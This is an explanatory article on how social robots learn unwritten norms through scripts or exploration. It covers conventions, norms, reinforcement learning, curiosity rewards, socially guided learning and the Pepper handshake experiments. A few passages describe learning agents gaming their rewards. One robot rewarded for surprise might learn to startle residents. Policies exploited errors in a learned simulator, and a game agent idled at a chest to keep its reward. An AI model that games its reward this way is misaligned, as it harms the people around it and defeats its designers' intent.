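# Robot exploration and the learning of social norms

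## Scripts, exploration and social norms: the basic ideas

A social robot works among people and interacts with them. Besides doing its job, it has to behave in ways that those people accept, and they seldom write down what they accept. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces its test of software agents with the example of a care robot on its first day in a residential home. The robot has a map of the building and a list of deliveries, but no information about where it may pass without disturbing anyone, which armchair one resident regards as hers, or how people line up when the snacks arrive.

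Designers can prepare a robot for social norms by writing a script or by letting it explore. A script is a behaviour sequence or set of rules fixed before the robot meets anyone. A robot explores when it takes actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Suppose the shortest way to the kitchen runs between the armchairs and the television. A scripted robot without a rule about televisions takes that way every evening, however much the residents complain, until an engineer changes the rules. An exploring robot may take it once, register the complaints, try the way behind the chairs and keep using it. But it has to provoke some of the complaints it learns from, which means disturbing the residents.

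Researchers have studied this kind of learning with robots among real people, simulated robots, and software agents that move through grid worlds or exchange text. Applying results from one setting to another requires care because the feedback can differ. For example, a program in a grid world can receive an unmistakable signal when it breaks a rule, but a robot in a lounge has to recognise a frown as a sign that it has done so.

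### Conventions

Some of the home's expectations are social conventions. A social convention is one of several workable solutions to a repeated coordination problem, and people follow it because they expect the others to. Greetings are the usual example. A handshake, a bow and a kiss on the cheek all work, as long as a group settles on the same one. The idea goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, whose 1969 account is arguably still the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One Thought* (2026).

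*Modeling the Formation of Social Conventions from Embodied Real-Time Interactions* (Freire, Moulin-Frier and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the structure with a game called Choosing Sides. Two drivers meet in the middle of a narrow road, and each has to turn left or right. If both turn to their own left, or both to their own right, they pass each other; otherwise they crash. A robot and a resident who meet in a corridor have the same problem. Each cell of the table gives the row player's payoff first and the column player's second.

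| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 10, 10 | 0, 0 |
| Right | 0, 0 | 10, 10 |

Two of the cells give both players 10, and nothing in the table favours one cell over the other, so in that sense the convention is arbitrary. It is also self-sustaining, because once both players keep left, a player who alone switches to the right drops from 10 to 0. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing strategy while the others keep theirs.

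Each player's best choice depends on what they expect the other to do. A player who thinks the other will go left with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from going left and 10(1 − *p*) from going right, so left is better whenever *p* is above one half. A robot that has no idea which side the residents use can only set *p* at one half, so it expects 5 from either side. Measuring the corridor won't raise that figure, because the robot needs to know the residents' habits.

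Coordination sometimes requires people to do different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) gives the example of a dropped phone call. If both people call back, both get a busy signal, and if both wait, nobody talks. One has to call while the other waits, and each would rather wait and save the cost of the call. Two parties at a narrow doorway are in much the same position.

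Lewis's full definition requires that everyone in the group conform to the regularity and expect the others to conform. They must have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions, and each must want everyone to conform so long as no more than one person strays. There must also be an alternative regularity, incompatible with the existing one, that would have met the same conditions. Finally, all this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

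Philosophers have objected to almost every part of this, and some of the objections affect what a robot could find out. Tyler Burge argued that people can follow a convention without knowing that any alternative exists, and imagined an isolated society that believes its language is the only possible one. If Burge is right, interviewing the residents will not produce a full list of their conventions, because they will see some conventions as the only way to do things. Margaret Gilbert pointed to the custom of sending thank-you notes after a dinner party, which may survive as a convention in a circle where few people still send them, and which a robot would miss if it only counted notes.

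### Norms, sanctions and silly rules

A social norm is a community's shared classification of behaviour as acceptable or not, backed by reactions to violations. In *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split this into a classification scheme, which labels every action as punishable or not, and an enforcement scheme, which penalises the punishable actions. They note that for most of history, enforcement has come from ordinary group members who punished voluntarily.

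A sanction is any reaction that marks behaviour as unacceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020) lists disapproving body language, open criticism, gossip, ostracism and physical violence as examples. In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) stress that people often punish through silence, avoidance or exclusion, none of which identifies the rule at issue. A resident who leaves the lounge when the robot comes in may be sanctioning it or may be leaving for an unrelated reason.

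How common a behaviour is doesn't reliably show whether it is a norm. Most people brush their teeth in the morning, but they would do so whatever others did, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) uses the habit as an example of a common behaviour that is not a norm. A norm can also affect behaviour when nobody is seen following it. In a study of the Ik, starving hunters went out alone so that they would not have to share their prey. The norm of sharing explained what they did, although an observer would have seen no sharing. Cristina Bicchieri's influential account explains both cases through expectations. On her view, people follow a social norm because they prefer to conform if they expect that others do (an empirical expectation) and that others think they ought to (a normative expectation). A robot that copies the majority has evidence only about what people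 do, so it also needs their reactions to learn what they think one ought to do.

The relation between conventions and norms is disputed. Lewis held that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one acts against everybody's preferences, including his own, and so invites reproach. Gilbert replied that a tendency is not enough, since rational agents could keep a Lewisian convention without ever enforcing it. Work on software agents mostly distinguishes the two by the interests involved. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) contrasts conventions, where individual and collective interests agree, with "essential norms", where they conflict. Carrying litter to a bin takes effort and benefits everyone else, so everyone is tempted not to do it. Sanctions are therefore much more important for litter than in Choosing Sides, where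 nobody is tempted to break the pattern.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) distinguishes important rules from silly ones. A rule is important if one person's compliance directly benefits someone else, as with a ban on speeding. A silly rule, such as a dress code, is an enforced norm whose content is arbitrary and has no direct effect on anyone's welfare. Keeping left is also arbitrary, but it is not a silly rule, because breaking it can cause a crash.

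The main example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four hours or more a day making and repairing arrows. They smoke even the feathers, and use only dark ones. On nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 arrows and used 9. A machine that learned arrow-making by working out which steps improve the arrow would drop much of this, and so break the community's norms. People's reactions are the evidence that these are norms. The one man who makes overlong arrows with bright feathers is mocked and lives apart from village life. "Silly" is a technical label here, since the feathers have religious meaning for the Awá.

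### Learning from reward

An exploring robot needs a way to use the results of its actions to improve its behaviour. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward over time. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes a cycle that most such methods share. The robot observes the state of its surroundings and chooses an action using its policy, a mapping from observations to actions. It then receives a numerical reward and observes the new state. It uses this experience to adjust the policy and repeats the cycle.

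Many methods adjust the policy by way of value estimates. The robot keeps a running estimate Q(a) of how much reward action *a* brings, and after each try it corrects the estimate. Ghasemi and Ebrahimi (2024), in *Introduction to Reinforcement Learning*, give the basic rule, where R is the reward just received and α, the learning rate, is a number between 0 and 1:

new Q(a) = old Q(a) + α × [R − old Q(a)]

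Suppose the care robot starts with estimates of 0 for both routes to the kitchen and uses a learning rate of 0.5. It crosses in front of the television, gains 1 for speed and loses 3 for the complaints, so R is −2. The estimate for that route moves halfway from 0 to −2 and becomes −1. The robot then takes the slower route behind the chairs and earns 0.5, which raises the estimate for that route to 0.25. The robot now rates the second route higher.

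If the robot always took the action it rated highest, it would never find out that the residents had moved the television or stopped caring. The simplest remedy is epsilon-greedy choice, in which the robot picks an action at random with probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. With two routes and an ε of 0.1, half of the random picks are the better route, so the robot crosses in front of the screen on about one evening in twenty. It keeps doing so as long as ε stays at 0.1, even long after the residents have made their view clear.

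In longer tasks, an action may bring no immediate reward but lead to one later. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out Q-learning, a standard algorithm that accounts for this, with the same epsilon-greedy choice. The robot keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state. After each action, it moves that estimate towards the immediate reward plus a discounted share of the best value it can expect from the next state.

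The arithmetic is easy compared with obtaining the reward signal. In the example, someone had to decide that complaints subtract 3 and speed adds 1, and the robot had to recognise a complaint and connect it with its route rather than, say, the noise of its motors. Some designs add a reward that the robot generates itself, for instance for novelty, which is called intrinsic motivation. Ghasemi and Ebrahimi also describe this kind of feedback as evaluative, meaning that it grades the action taken but doesn't indicate which action would have been right.

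### The case for and against scripts

A script avoids all of these difficulties. Its designers can read, test and correct it before the robot meets any residents, and the residents can get used to a machine that does the same thing every day. In 2015 Carlucci, Nardi and colleagues described a robot that worked this way in *Explicit Representation of Social Norms for Social Robots*. Each norm paired a condition with an action that became mandatory when the condition held. They list eleven norms. For example, the robot greets people when it meets them. If someone close by blocks its way, it stops and asks to pass. When it needs help, it approaches someone, says please and explains why, and it says thank you after receiving help.

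The robot's task was to collect pages from a printer and take them through a closed door. It had no arms, so one person had to put the paper on its tray and another had to open the door. A planner first produced a sequence with no social actions: go to the printer, have the paper loaded, go to the door, have it opened, pass through. A second program then checked which conditions held at each step and inserted the matching social actions. For example, because the robot needed help before the loading step and nobody was near, it had to approach someone, which also required a greeting, a "please" and an explanation. The plan grew from 12 actions to 34. Because the norms were listed separately from the task, the researchers could switch any of them on or off and generate a new plan automatically.

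Carlucci and colleagues tested the robot in 70 runs over three days in a corridor of their department, with passers-by whom nobody had recruited or briefed. An operator confirmed what people said so that speech-recognition errors would not affect the results. In 42% of the runs the robot completed its task with human help, and in 6% the person was willing but the task failed. In 10% the person refused, and in 42% the person did not answer. They state that these figures do not measure whether the norms helped, and they report no comparison of runs with and without particular norms. None of the script's eleven rules deals with a person who walks on in silence, although this happened as often as success, and the robot could not change anything in response.

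A designer could add a rule for silence and then one for the next surprise, but the list would probably never be complete, for several reasons. According to Wynn and colleagues, communities classify nearly every behaviour as acceptable or not, so the number of rules is enormous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a numerical speed limit is hard to apply, because whether a driver really broke it may depend on visibility or on children nearby, and that the rules people enforce can come to differ from the rules they announce. Norms also differ between communities, so a script that fits one care home may offend in another. They also change over time, and new ones can form quickly even among complete strangers. *Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies of how software agents identify norms, concludes that specifying every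 norm by hand is not viable in large and changing environments.

That conclusion concerns complete scripts. Most of these arguments don't apply to a system that has a short list of fixed rules for the most serious matters and learns the rest. Freire and colleagues built simulated robots on a similar plan, with a built-in reflex for avoiding collisions and a reinforcement learner on top of it that learns where to go.

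### Three different tasks

Studies in this field share a vocabulary, but they do not all give the learner the same task. In the care home, the residents already have norms, and the robot has to learn those norms correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues call a community open when it does not tell visitors its norms, so visitors have to detect them. They can do this by watching or by taking part, which Alcaraz and colleagues treat as separate research questions. The equivalent in Choosing Sides is that everyone else already keeps left and the newcomer only has to find that out.

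Two robots that meet in an empty building have to form a convention about which side to keep to. Either side works as long as they agree. They may well agree to keep right even though the residents, when they return, all keep left. Each robot then earns 10 whenever it meets the other robot and 0 whenever it meets a resident. An experiment in which learners reach a convention is therefore no evidence that they would match the one people use.

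Keeping a convention stable is a separate problem, because learners go on experimenting after they have agreed. Suppose two robots have settled on the left but both still choose at random 10% of the time (ε = 0.1). Each strays to the right 5% of the time, so they match in 90.5% of their meetings and earn 9.05 on average instead of 10. If one of them takes the other's stray moves as a sign that the convention has changed, it may start to stray more itself. The stability of a norm also depends on whether anyone punishes violations. Köster and colleagues studied this separately, using software agents in a grid world where certain berries are taboo. When an agent eats a taboo berry, the others see it change colour. The researchers fixed the taboos in advance, and the agents have to learn which berries to leave alone and whom to punish.

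## How a robot chooses what to try

### Random and softmax choice

Epsilon-greedy choice is easy to program, but it makes its random picks without regard to how bad an action is. If the care robot has a third route to the kitchen, a short cut through a resident's bedroom, its estimates might be 0.25 for going behind the chairs, −1 for going past the television and −5 for going through the bedroom. With an ε of 0.1, the robot goes through the bedroom on about one evening in thirty, as often as it crosses in front of the television.

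Softmax choice makes the probability of an action depend on its estimate. The robot picks action *a* with probability

P(a) = exp(Q(a)/τ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(b)/τ)

where the sum runs over every available action *b*, including *a* itself. The temperature τ (tau) is a positive number that sets how evenly the robot spreads its choices. The table gives the resulting probabilities for the three routes.

| | Behind the chairs | Past the television | Through the bedroom |
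|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 93.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Softmax, τ = 0.25 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| Softmax, τ = 1 | 77.4% | 22.2% | 0.4% |
| Softmax, τ = 5 | 47.0% | 36.6% | 16.4% |

At a temperature of 1, the robot enters the bedroom about once in 250 evenings but still takes the television route often enough to notice if the residents stop minding it. The right temperature depends on the scale of the rewards, so if the designers multiplied every reward by ten, they would need a temperature of 10 to get the same behaviour.

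Softmax steers the robot away from the bedroom only once the robot has a low estimate for it. Before the first visit, the estimate is still at its starting value of 0, which is higher than the −1 for the television route. At a temperature of 1, the robot would choose the bedroom on 38% of evenings until someone complained. Neither method lets the robot work out in advance which trials would teach it something.

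### Rewards for curiosity

Intrinsic motivation addresses this by rewarding the robot for learning. Under a definition in the survey *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, an activity is intrinsically motivating if its interest comes mainly from comparing pieces of information, regardless of what the information means. The robot can therefore get the same reward for an unexpected frown as for an unexpected smile.

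Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) list the main kinds of intrinsic reward in *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*. A novelty reward is given for new information. In a simple version, the robot counts its visits to each place and receives a reward of 1 divided by the count, so it favors rooms it hasn't seen over familiar ones. A surprise reward is given when the robot wrongly predicts what happens next. The two can differ. If a resident is in her usual armchair at three in the morning, the robot has seen her there before but may not have predicted it at that hour. In practice the two overlap, because some novelty models also use prediction error.

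A known weakness of rewarding surprise is that a robot can collect reward without learning anything. For example, it can never predict the next picture on a television that changes channels at random, so it can keep earning reward by watching the screen forever.

A learning-progress reward avoids this because it depends on how much the robot's predictions improve. *Toward Computational Motivation for Multi-Agent Systems and Swarms* describes this approach in its account of a typology by Oudeyer and Kaplan. If the robot's error about the television is 0.8 every evening, its progress is zero and it moves on. If its error about a swing door falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and then to 0.3, it gets a reward of 0.3 and then 0.2, and the rewards stop once it can predict the door. The robot therefore works on whatever it is currently getting better at predicting.

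Competence rewards are based on what the robot can do. Qureshi and colleagues describe a system in which one level selects a goal and a second level selects actions to reach it, and the reward depends on how close the robot came. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* describes models that estimate the probability of reaching a goal and generate high motivation either when that probability is low or while it is rising. Both versions make a robot practise, but the low-probability version could also keep it trying a task it will never manage, such as opening a locked door.

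Empowerment measures how much a robot's actions can influence what it later observes. Formally, it is the maximum mutual information between the actions and the future state, which is the most information, in bits, that the outcome can provide about the action. If four possible moves lead to four distinguishable places, empowerment is 2 bits. In a corner where all four moves leave the robot where it is, empowerment is 0. A robot rewarded for empowerment therefore stays in open space, where it can reach many different places.

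*Learning What Matters* (2026) divides current methods into curiosity-driven and uncertainty-driven approaches, the second of which favour actions that reduce uncertainty. It distinguishes uncertainty about what the robot has yet to learn from randomness that learning cannot remove, though it adds that the two often overlap in practice. One way to target the first kind is to train several predictive models on the same experience and reward the robot for going where their predictions disagree. If the robot watches a television showing random images, the models should eventually settle on the same average forecast, so the reward fades.

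Even a well-designed curiosity reward can produce dull behaviour. In *SENSEI*, Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025) let a simulated robot arm explore a desk with buttons, blocks and a drawer. An arm rewarded for disagreement among its models mostly stretched, while one rewarded for visual novelty mostly moved around the middle of the picture and hit the buttons there. A person would probably have opened the drawer, but both arms had found something new by the measure they were given.

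### What changes when people are present

Relatively few social robots have used this kind of curiosity. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics*, intrinsic motivation in that field has mostly meant keeping the robot's internal needs met. One reason for caution is that researchers can reset a simulated desk after every trial, but not the residents of a care home. Someone the robot annoyed on Monday remembers it on Tuesday, so the second trial starts under different conditions from the first. People who are annoyed may also leave, and then the robot learns only from those who stay. Others can lose interest, as Qureshi and colleagues saw when passers-by stopped responding to a greeting robot that repeated itself.

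A robot's trials also influence the behaviour it is trying to learn about. Some research on automated cars uses this deliberately. *Active Probing and Influencing Human Behaviors Via Autonomous Agents* (2023) describes a simulated car that provokes reactions from a human driver to find out what that driver wants. It did better than a car that only watched, but the method assumed that the driver doesn't adapt. In an example from *Multimodal Belief-Space Covariance Steering with Active Probing and Influence for Interactive Driving* (2026), an automated car and a human driver have to settle who crosses first. The car makes small probing movements while keeping an estimate of the worst outcomes within a limit. The driver takes a probe as a commitment to go first and yields, which is weak evidence about what the driver would have done without the probe. Similarly, if a care robot edges towards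 a resident and she steps aside, she may be following a norm of giving way to robots or just avoiding being hit.

Some actions also have consequences that the robot can't reverse. *EMPIRIC* (2026) tested a robot planner that runs experiments to correct its own model of the physical world. In a task where a balloon could burst against the ceiling, the full system succeeded in all five runs. It succeeded in three of five without an explicit estimate of its own uncertainty, and in two of five without a step that fitted the model's parameters to the data. The balloon burst in all five failed runs. In one, the planner relied on a forecast of 15 mm of clearance although its earlier forecasts had been off by more than that. Frightening a resident, like bursting a balloon, is arguably harder to undo than taking a wrong turn in a corridor.

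A robot rewarded for surprise could learn to frighten people. Residents who are watching television are easy to predict. If the robot comes up fast from behind, someone may jump or drop a cup, and the robot's prediction will be badly wrong. That error earns it a high reward, and reinforcement learning makes it more likely to repeat the approach. This example is inferred from how the reward works, not taken from an experiment with people.

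There is indirect support from simulated arms. Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to See through Action*, rewarded robot arms partly for errors in predicting what the camera would show next. Large movements tend to change the picture a lot and so cause large errors, which biased the arms towards large movements. To reduce this, the researchers trained a second predictor to estimate how big the error usually is in a given situation. Leaving aside a small constant, the corrected reward is

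reward = max(0, log(error) − log(expected error))

When the predicted error is 2, a movement with an error of 2 gets no reward, and one with an error of 4 gets about 0.69. Compared with rewarding the arms only for images that were hard to reconstruct, adding the raw prediction error to the reward cut the vision model's reconstruction error by 6.8%, and adding the corrected version cut it by 14.5%.

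The same correction would probably not stop a robot from startling people at first, because a first startle is unexpected by any measure. The reward would shrink as the robot learned to predict the reaction, but the robot could renew it by startling someone new or finding a new way to startle people. A learning-progress reward has a similar problem, since the robot receives it for as long as its predictions improve. Rewarding correct predictions instead can make a robot too passive. With heavy penalties for errors, Qureshi and colleagues' robot mostly waited.

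### Socially Guided Exploration

People can also help a robot decide what to try. In 2007, Thomaz and Breazeal described an early system built on this idea in *Robot Learning via Socially Guided Exploration*. Their robot, Leonardo, had an expressive face and a set of toy boxes with switches, levers and buttons. It started with no knowledge of how the boxes worked.

Two drives, novelty and mastery, controlled the robot's exploration. Each was a number between 0 and 1 that started at 0.5. Each change in the playroom raised the novelty drive for 30 seconds divided by the number of times that change had occurred. The first time a lid opened, the drive rose for 30 seconds, and the tenth time it rose for 3. The mastery drive was the robot's average success rate at the tasks it could start from its current situation.

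The drives selected what Leonardo did next, rather than adding to the reward like the intrinsic rewards above. After a sharp rise in novelty, it could create a new task, with the change it had just seen as the goal. When mastery was low, it could practise a task it already knew. When novelty was low or mastery high, it could try an action on some object. Leonardo then improved at each task through ordinary reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise.

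A human partner could suggest an action, point at an object, name an event worth remembering, or move the toys. Suggestions made Leonardo more likely to try something, but it could still choose to practise instead. Leonardo's face showed the partner what it was doing, with a look of surprise when it was creating a task and of concentration when it was practising one.

Thomaz and Breazeal compared a session in which Leonardo learned alone with one in which a person guided it. The toy was a box that switched between green and red when pressed. Sliding a control to the right opened the lid only when the box was green, and sliding it to the left closed the lid only when the box was red. In its first 50 or so actions alone, Leonardo learned tasks for all four states: open, closed, green and red. But each task was tied to the specific situation in which Leonardo had learned it. For example, it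 had not learned that it could turn the box green whether the lid was open or closed.

In the guided session, five of the six tasks Leonardo created began with an action its partner had suggested, and the partner had named four of the six. Leonardo also generalised, learning that it could make the box red with the lid open or closed. After the partner had moved the box around, Leonardo learned that the box's location didn't affect whether it could turn the box red or open it.

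The comparison used one session of each kind and a single partner, so it illustrates how guidance can work but doesn't measure how much it helps. Leonardo was also learning about a box rather than about what its partner approved of. Still, the approach would suit a care home. If a resident suggested the route behind the chairs, people there wouldn't have to put up with the robot trying the other routes on later evenings.

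### Learning by watching a partner

Thomaz and other colleagues then studied partners who give no instructions and carry on with their own activities. In *Exploiting Social Partners in Robot Learning* (Cakmak, DePalma and colleagues, 2010), a simulated robot learned which objects make a sound and which actions produce it. The 24 objects and 24 actions gave 576 combinations. The robot could try 28 of them, about 5%, before a classifier predicted the rest. The main measure was recall, the share of sound-making combinations that the classifier recognised.

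When it was alone, the robot explored at random, looked for novelty, or stuck to objects and actions similar to ones that had already worked. In the social conditions, a second robot acted on the same objects, and the first robot used what it saw in one of four ways.

| Strategy | Objects the learner tries | Actions the learner tries |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulus enhancement | Similar to those the partner handles | Random |
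| Emulation | Similar to those the partner handles, if a sound followed | Random |
| Mimicking | Random | Similar to the partner's |
| Imitation | Similar to those the partner handles | Similar to the partner's |

Mimicking and imitation each had a blind version, which copied everything, and a goal-based version, which copied only what had produced a sound.

When sounds were common, a robot exploring alone did about as well as the social learners. With twice as many tries, random and novelty-based exploration reached a recall of 90 to 100% in settings where half or three quarters of the objects made a sound. Social learning did better when sounds were rare. In the hardest setting for the lone robot, only one object and one action produced the sound, so a random try succeeded with probability 1/576. At that rate, 116 tries would find the sound in about 18% of sessions. The most helpful partner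 in the study made the sound in 60% of its demonstrations, so it would show the sound within two demonstrations 84% of the time.

The best strategy depended on what was rare. When few objects made a sound, it helped the learner to watch which objects its partner handled, and when few actions worked, it helped to copy the partner's actions. Cakmak and colleagues checked this on two physical robots, with four objects, 18 actions and eight tries per run. The table gives average recall over five runs.

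| Working action | Working objects | Stimulus enhancement | Blind mimicking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any poke | Both small ones | 70% | 100% |
| Any poke | Only the small green one | 86% | 60% |
| One particular grasp | Both small ones | 0% | 100% |
| One particular grasp | Only the small green one | 20% | 100% |

In these runs, the partner always demonstrated the sound. It also sent the learner a message describing its action and the result, so the learner didn't have to interpret what it saw.

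The partner's aims also mattered. When the simulated partner was pursuing something else and seldom made a sound, blind copying led the learner to the wrong objects and actions, and goal-based learners did better. But when the partner behaved like a teacher, showing the right object or action without completing the task, goal-based learners ignored these useful hints and blind copiers did better. A care robot would have to judge which kind of partner it was watching.

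Imitation had high recall almost everywhere, but its overall accuracy was poor. The learner had seen so many successes and so few failures that its classifier predicted sounds where there were none. Cakmak and colleagues suggest combining imitation with self-exploration, which collects the missing examples of failures.

For norms this bias could be serious. A robot that imitates the residents sees mostly acceptable behaviour, because the residents largely keep to their own norms. It could learn how to join the queue for snacks, because few ways of approaching the trolley are right and the residents demonstrate one every day. It would learn much less about which armchair to leave alone, because nobody demonstrates the mistake of sitting in it. In a room of noisy toys, the robot can fill this gap by exploring on its own, but in a lounge that would mean offending the residents.

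### Guidance from models and practice in learned simulations

Leonardo got its sense of what was worth trying from its partner, while recent systems often get it from an AI model. After seeing robot arms mostly stretch, Sancaktar and colleagues showed GPT-4, a model that can interpret pictures, pairs of images from earlier exploration and asked which was more interesting. They turned its answers into a reward. The robot also learned a world model, a program that predicts what the robot will observe and the reward it will receive after an action. In dull situations, the robot mainly headed for something interesting. Once there, it gave more weight to disagreement among its predictive models, which led it to try new actions.

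The simulated arm then handled most of the objects on the desk more often than the arms driven by curiosity alone did. Rewarding only interesting states was not enough, though. In a dungeon game, an agent rewarded this way carried a key to a locked chest and stayed there without opening it, because standing at the chest with the key counted as interesting and opening it would have ended the episode.

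*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to a physical arm. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, used images of the table to generate instructions, such as pushing or stacking the objects on it. A second model carried out the instructions. The researchers deliberately varied the wording because small changes led the arm to behave differently. They preferred this method to novelty or uncertainty rewards because it required no reward design. It also varied what the arm was trying to do, whereas random noise would only have varied its movements. Limits on the joints prevented drastic motions, and the arm retrieved objects that drifted out of reach, so it could play unattended for up to eight hours.

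A video model trained on thirty hours of play learned to predict what the cameras will show after each movement. The arm's policy then practised inside this learned simulation, and its success rate on the real table rose by up to 65%. Another video model was trained instead on human demonstrations, which were mostly successes, and its most common error was to show the arm succeeding when it would have failed. Policies that practised in that model learned to exploit its errors, and their success rate on the real table fell.

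World models can also help a robot choose where to look before it moves. *WOLF* (2026) describes a drone that predicts what each possible move would reveal beyond its current view, and reports tests in simulation and the real world. In *EpicWorldModel* (2026), a simulated robot has to find the fridge in an unfamiliar kitchen and plans its movements partly to reduce its uncertainty. When less than half of the fridge was visible at the start, this exploration raised its success rate from one in six to five in six.

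A robot that could rehearse its social experiments in the same way would disturb fewer people. But these systems explored objects and rooms, while a simulation of a care home would have to predict how residents react. If the simulation were trained mostly on encounters that went well, it would probably repeat the error of the demonstration-trained video model and show residents accepting whatever the robot tried. Correcting that would require recordings of encounters that went badly, which are hard to collect without upsetting people.

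## A robot that learned to greet people by trial and error

In *Robot gains Social Intelligence through Multimodal Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2017) at Osaka University put a humanoid robot called Pepper in a cafeteria, a department reception and several common rooms. The robot had to learn which greeting suits which situation. The researchers let it try out greetings on whoever came past, and so collected both good and bad encounters.

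Pepper could take four actions: wait, look at someone and follow them with its head, wave and say hello, or hold out its right hand for a few seconds. A touch sensor under a woollen glove registered whether anyone took the hand. If someone did, the robot gripped their hand, said "Nice to meet you" and received a reward of 1. If nobody did, the reward was −0.1. The reward for the other three actions was 0.

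The robot chose its actions with a deep Q-network, a neural network trained by Q-learning to estimate the value of each action directly from images. At each step it used the last eight frames, or 0.8 seconds, from a camera and a depth sensor. Several frames can show things that a single picture can't, such as whether a person is coming or going. One network processed the greyscale pictures and another the depth pictures, and the robot averaged their estimates.

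The robot worked for about four hours a day on 14 days and took 13,938 steps in all. Training during a session would have made it freeze in front of people, so the researchers stored every step and trained the networks after each session.

They then tested it on 560 scenes that it had not seen in training. Three volunteers watched each scene, saw the robot's decision and voted on whether it was right. The volunteers approved 90.7% of the decisions, a figure listed in the results as the true positive rate. It was 71.8% with greyscale pictures alone and 66.2% with depth pictures alone. The published accuracy is 95.3%, but judging by the other published figures, this treats each scene as four yes-or-no questions, one for each action. A robot that waves when it should wait gets two of the four right, so it scores 50% for that scene, and random choices would score about 62% overall.

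### When offering a hand pays

The size of the penalty determines how sure the robot has to be before it holds out its hand. Suppose an offer succeeds with probability *p* and a failure costs *c*. Looking only one step ahead, the robot can expect *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) from an offer and 0 from anything else, so an offer pays when

*p* > *c* ÷ (1 + *c*)

The table gives this threshold for five penalties. The last column gives the average reward per offer for a robot that makes offers at random times, if 17% of them succeed. The same group later measured this success rate.

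| Penalty for a failed offer | Offer pays if the chance of success exceeds | Average reward per random offer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | +0.17 |
| 0.1 | 9% | +0.09 |
| 0.2 | 17% | about 0 |
| 0.5 | 33% | −0.25 |
| 1 | 50% | −0.66 |

Qureshi and colleagues trained a separate version of the system with each of these penalties and had its decisions judged in the same way. The version with a penalty of 0.1 did best. With no penalty the robot always tried to shake hands, and with a penalty of 1 it was reluctant to try. The behavior at both extremes fits the thresholds, but they can't explain why 0.1 was best, because that depended on what the volunteers considered good manners.

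A threshold of 9% makes the robot fairly pushy, since one accepted handshake makes up for ten refusals. The researchers describe its behaviour as going from "amiable" to "rude" as the penalty rises, so they consider the robot ruder when it holds back from offering its hand. A person trying to eat lunch in the cafeteria might instead find it ruder when it keeps offering.

The one-step calculation leaves out later rewards, which also shaped what the robot learned. Its discount factor was 0.99, so a handshake one step later was worth almost as much as an immediate one. This gave the robot a reason to look or wave, although neither action earned anything directly. In one recorded sequence, it waited while nobody was there, looked at two people who appeared, waved to them and then got a handshake. It went back to looking when the person's head was no longer turned towards it.

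### What the exploration cost

During the 14 days, the robot used epsilon-greedy choice, with an exploration rate that was meant to fall evenly from 1 to 0.1 over 28,000 steps. The number of steps it took depended on the wireless connection. With a good connection it managed 2,010 steps in four hours, and 14 such days would have given 28,140 steps, almost exactly the length of the schedule. It actually took about half as many, so the exploration rate never reached 0.1.

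The published figures are enough to estimate how much of its behaviour was random. After 13,938 steps, epsilon was

1 − 0.9 × 13,938 ÷ 28,000 ≈ 0.55

The probability of a random choice therefore averaged about 0.78 over the experiment, which implies roughly 10,800 random choices. A quarter of these, about 2,700, would have been handshake offers, or nearly 50 an hour. The robot also offered handshakes when it rated them highest. Even on the last day, more than half of its choices were random.

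These numbers are calculated from the stated schedule, as the researchers don't report a count. Some of the offers must have been made to an empty room, so fewer than 2,700 could have disturbed anyone. If 17% of the offers succeeded, about 460 ended in a handshake and 2,240 did not. At 1 point per handshake and a penalty of 0.1 per failed offer, the robot gained 460 points and lost 224. Its total reward from exploring was positive because the penalty for bothering people was so small.

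### Rewarding correct predictions

In the 2018 follow-up, Qureshi and colleagues dropped the handshake reward. They trained a second network to predict, from the scene and the chosen action, whether a handshake, eye contact and a smile would follow. The touch sensor and image-recognition software then detected what actually happened. The robot received a reward of 1 if all three predictions were right, −0.1 if all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise.

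The robot earned its reward for accurate predictions because the researchers wanted it to prefer actions whose consequences it could foresee, as they believe people do. *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* lists the reward simply as prediction error, which could be misread as a reward for surprise.

The researchers trained the new system on the recordings from the original 14 days, so nobody had to go through another round of exploration. Volunteers again judged its decisions on 560 recorded scenes. They also ran three live sessions in a public place, each with 600 steps over about two hours at lunchtime. One session used random choices, one the new system and one the original.

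| | Random choices | Handshake reward | Prediction reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions approved by the volunteers | 23.8% | 94.9% | 96.8% |
| Handshake offers accepted | 17.0% | 48.1% | 51.4% |

Both trained systems did far better than random choice, but the evidence that the second beat the first is weak. Their approval rates differed by 1.9 points, or about 11 scenes. The first system's rate had been 90.7% in the 2017 paper, so the gap between its two evaluations was larger than the gap between the two systems. In the live test, each system ran for only one day, and the researchers don't say how many handshakes it offered. The systems also used different discount factors, 0.99 and 0.9, so the reward was not the only difference between them.

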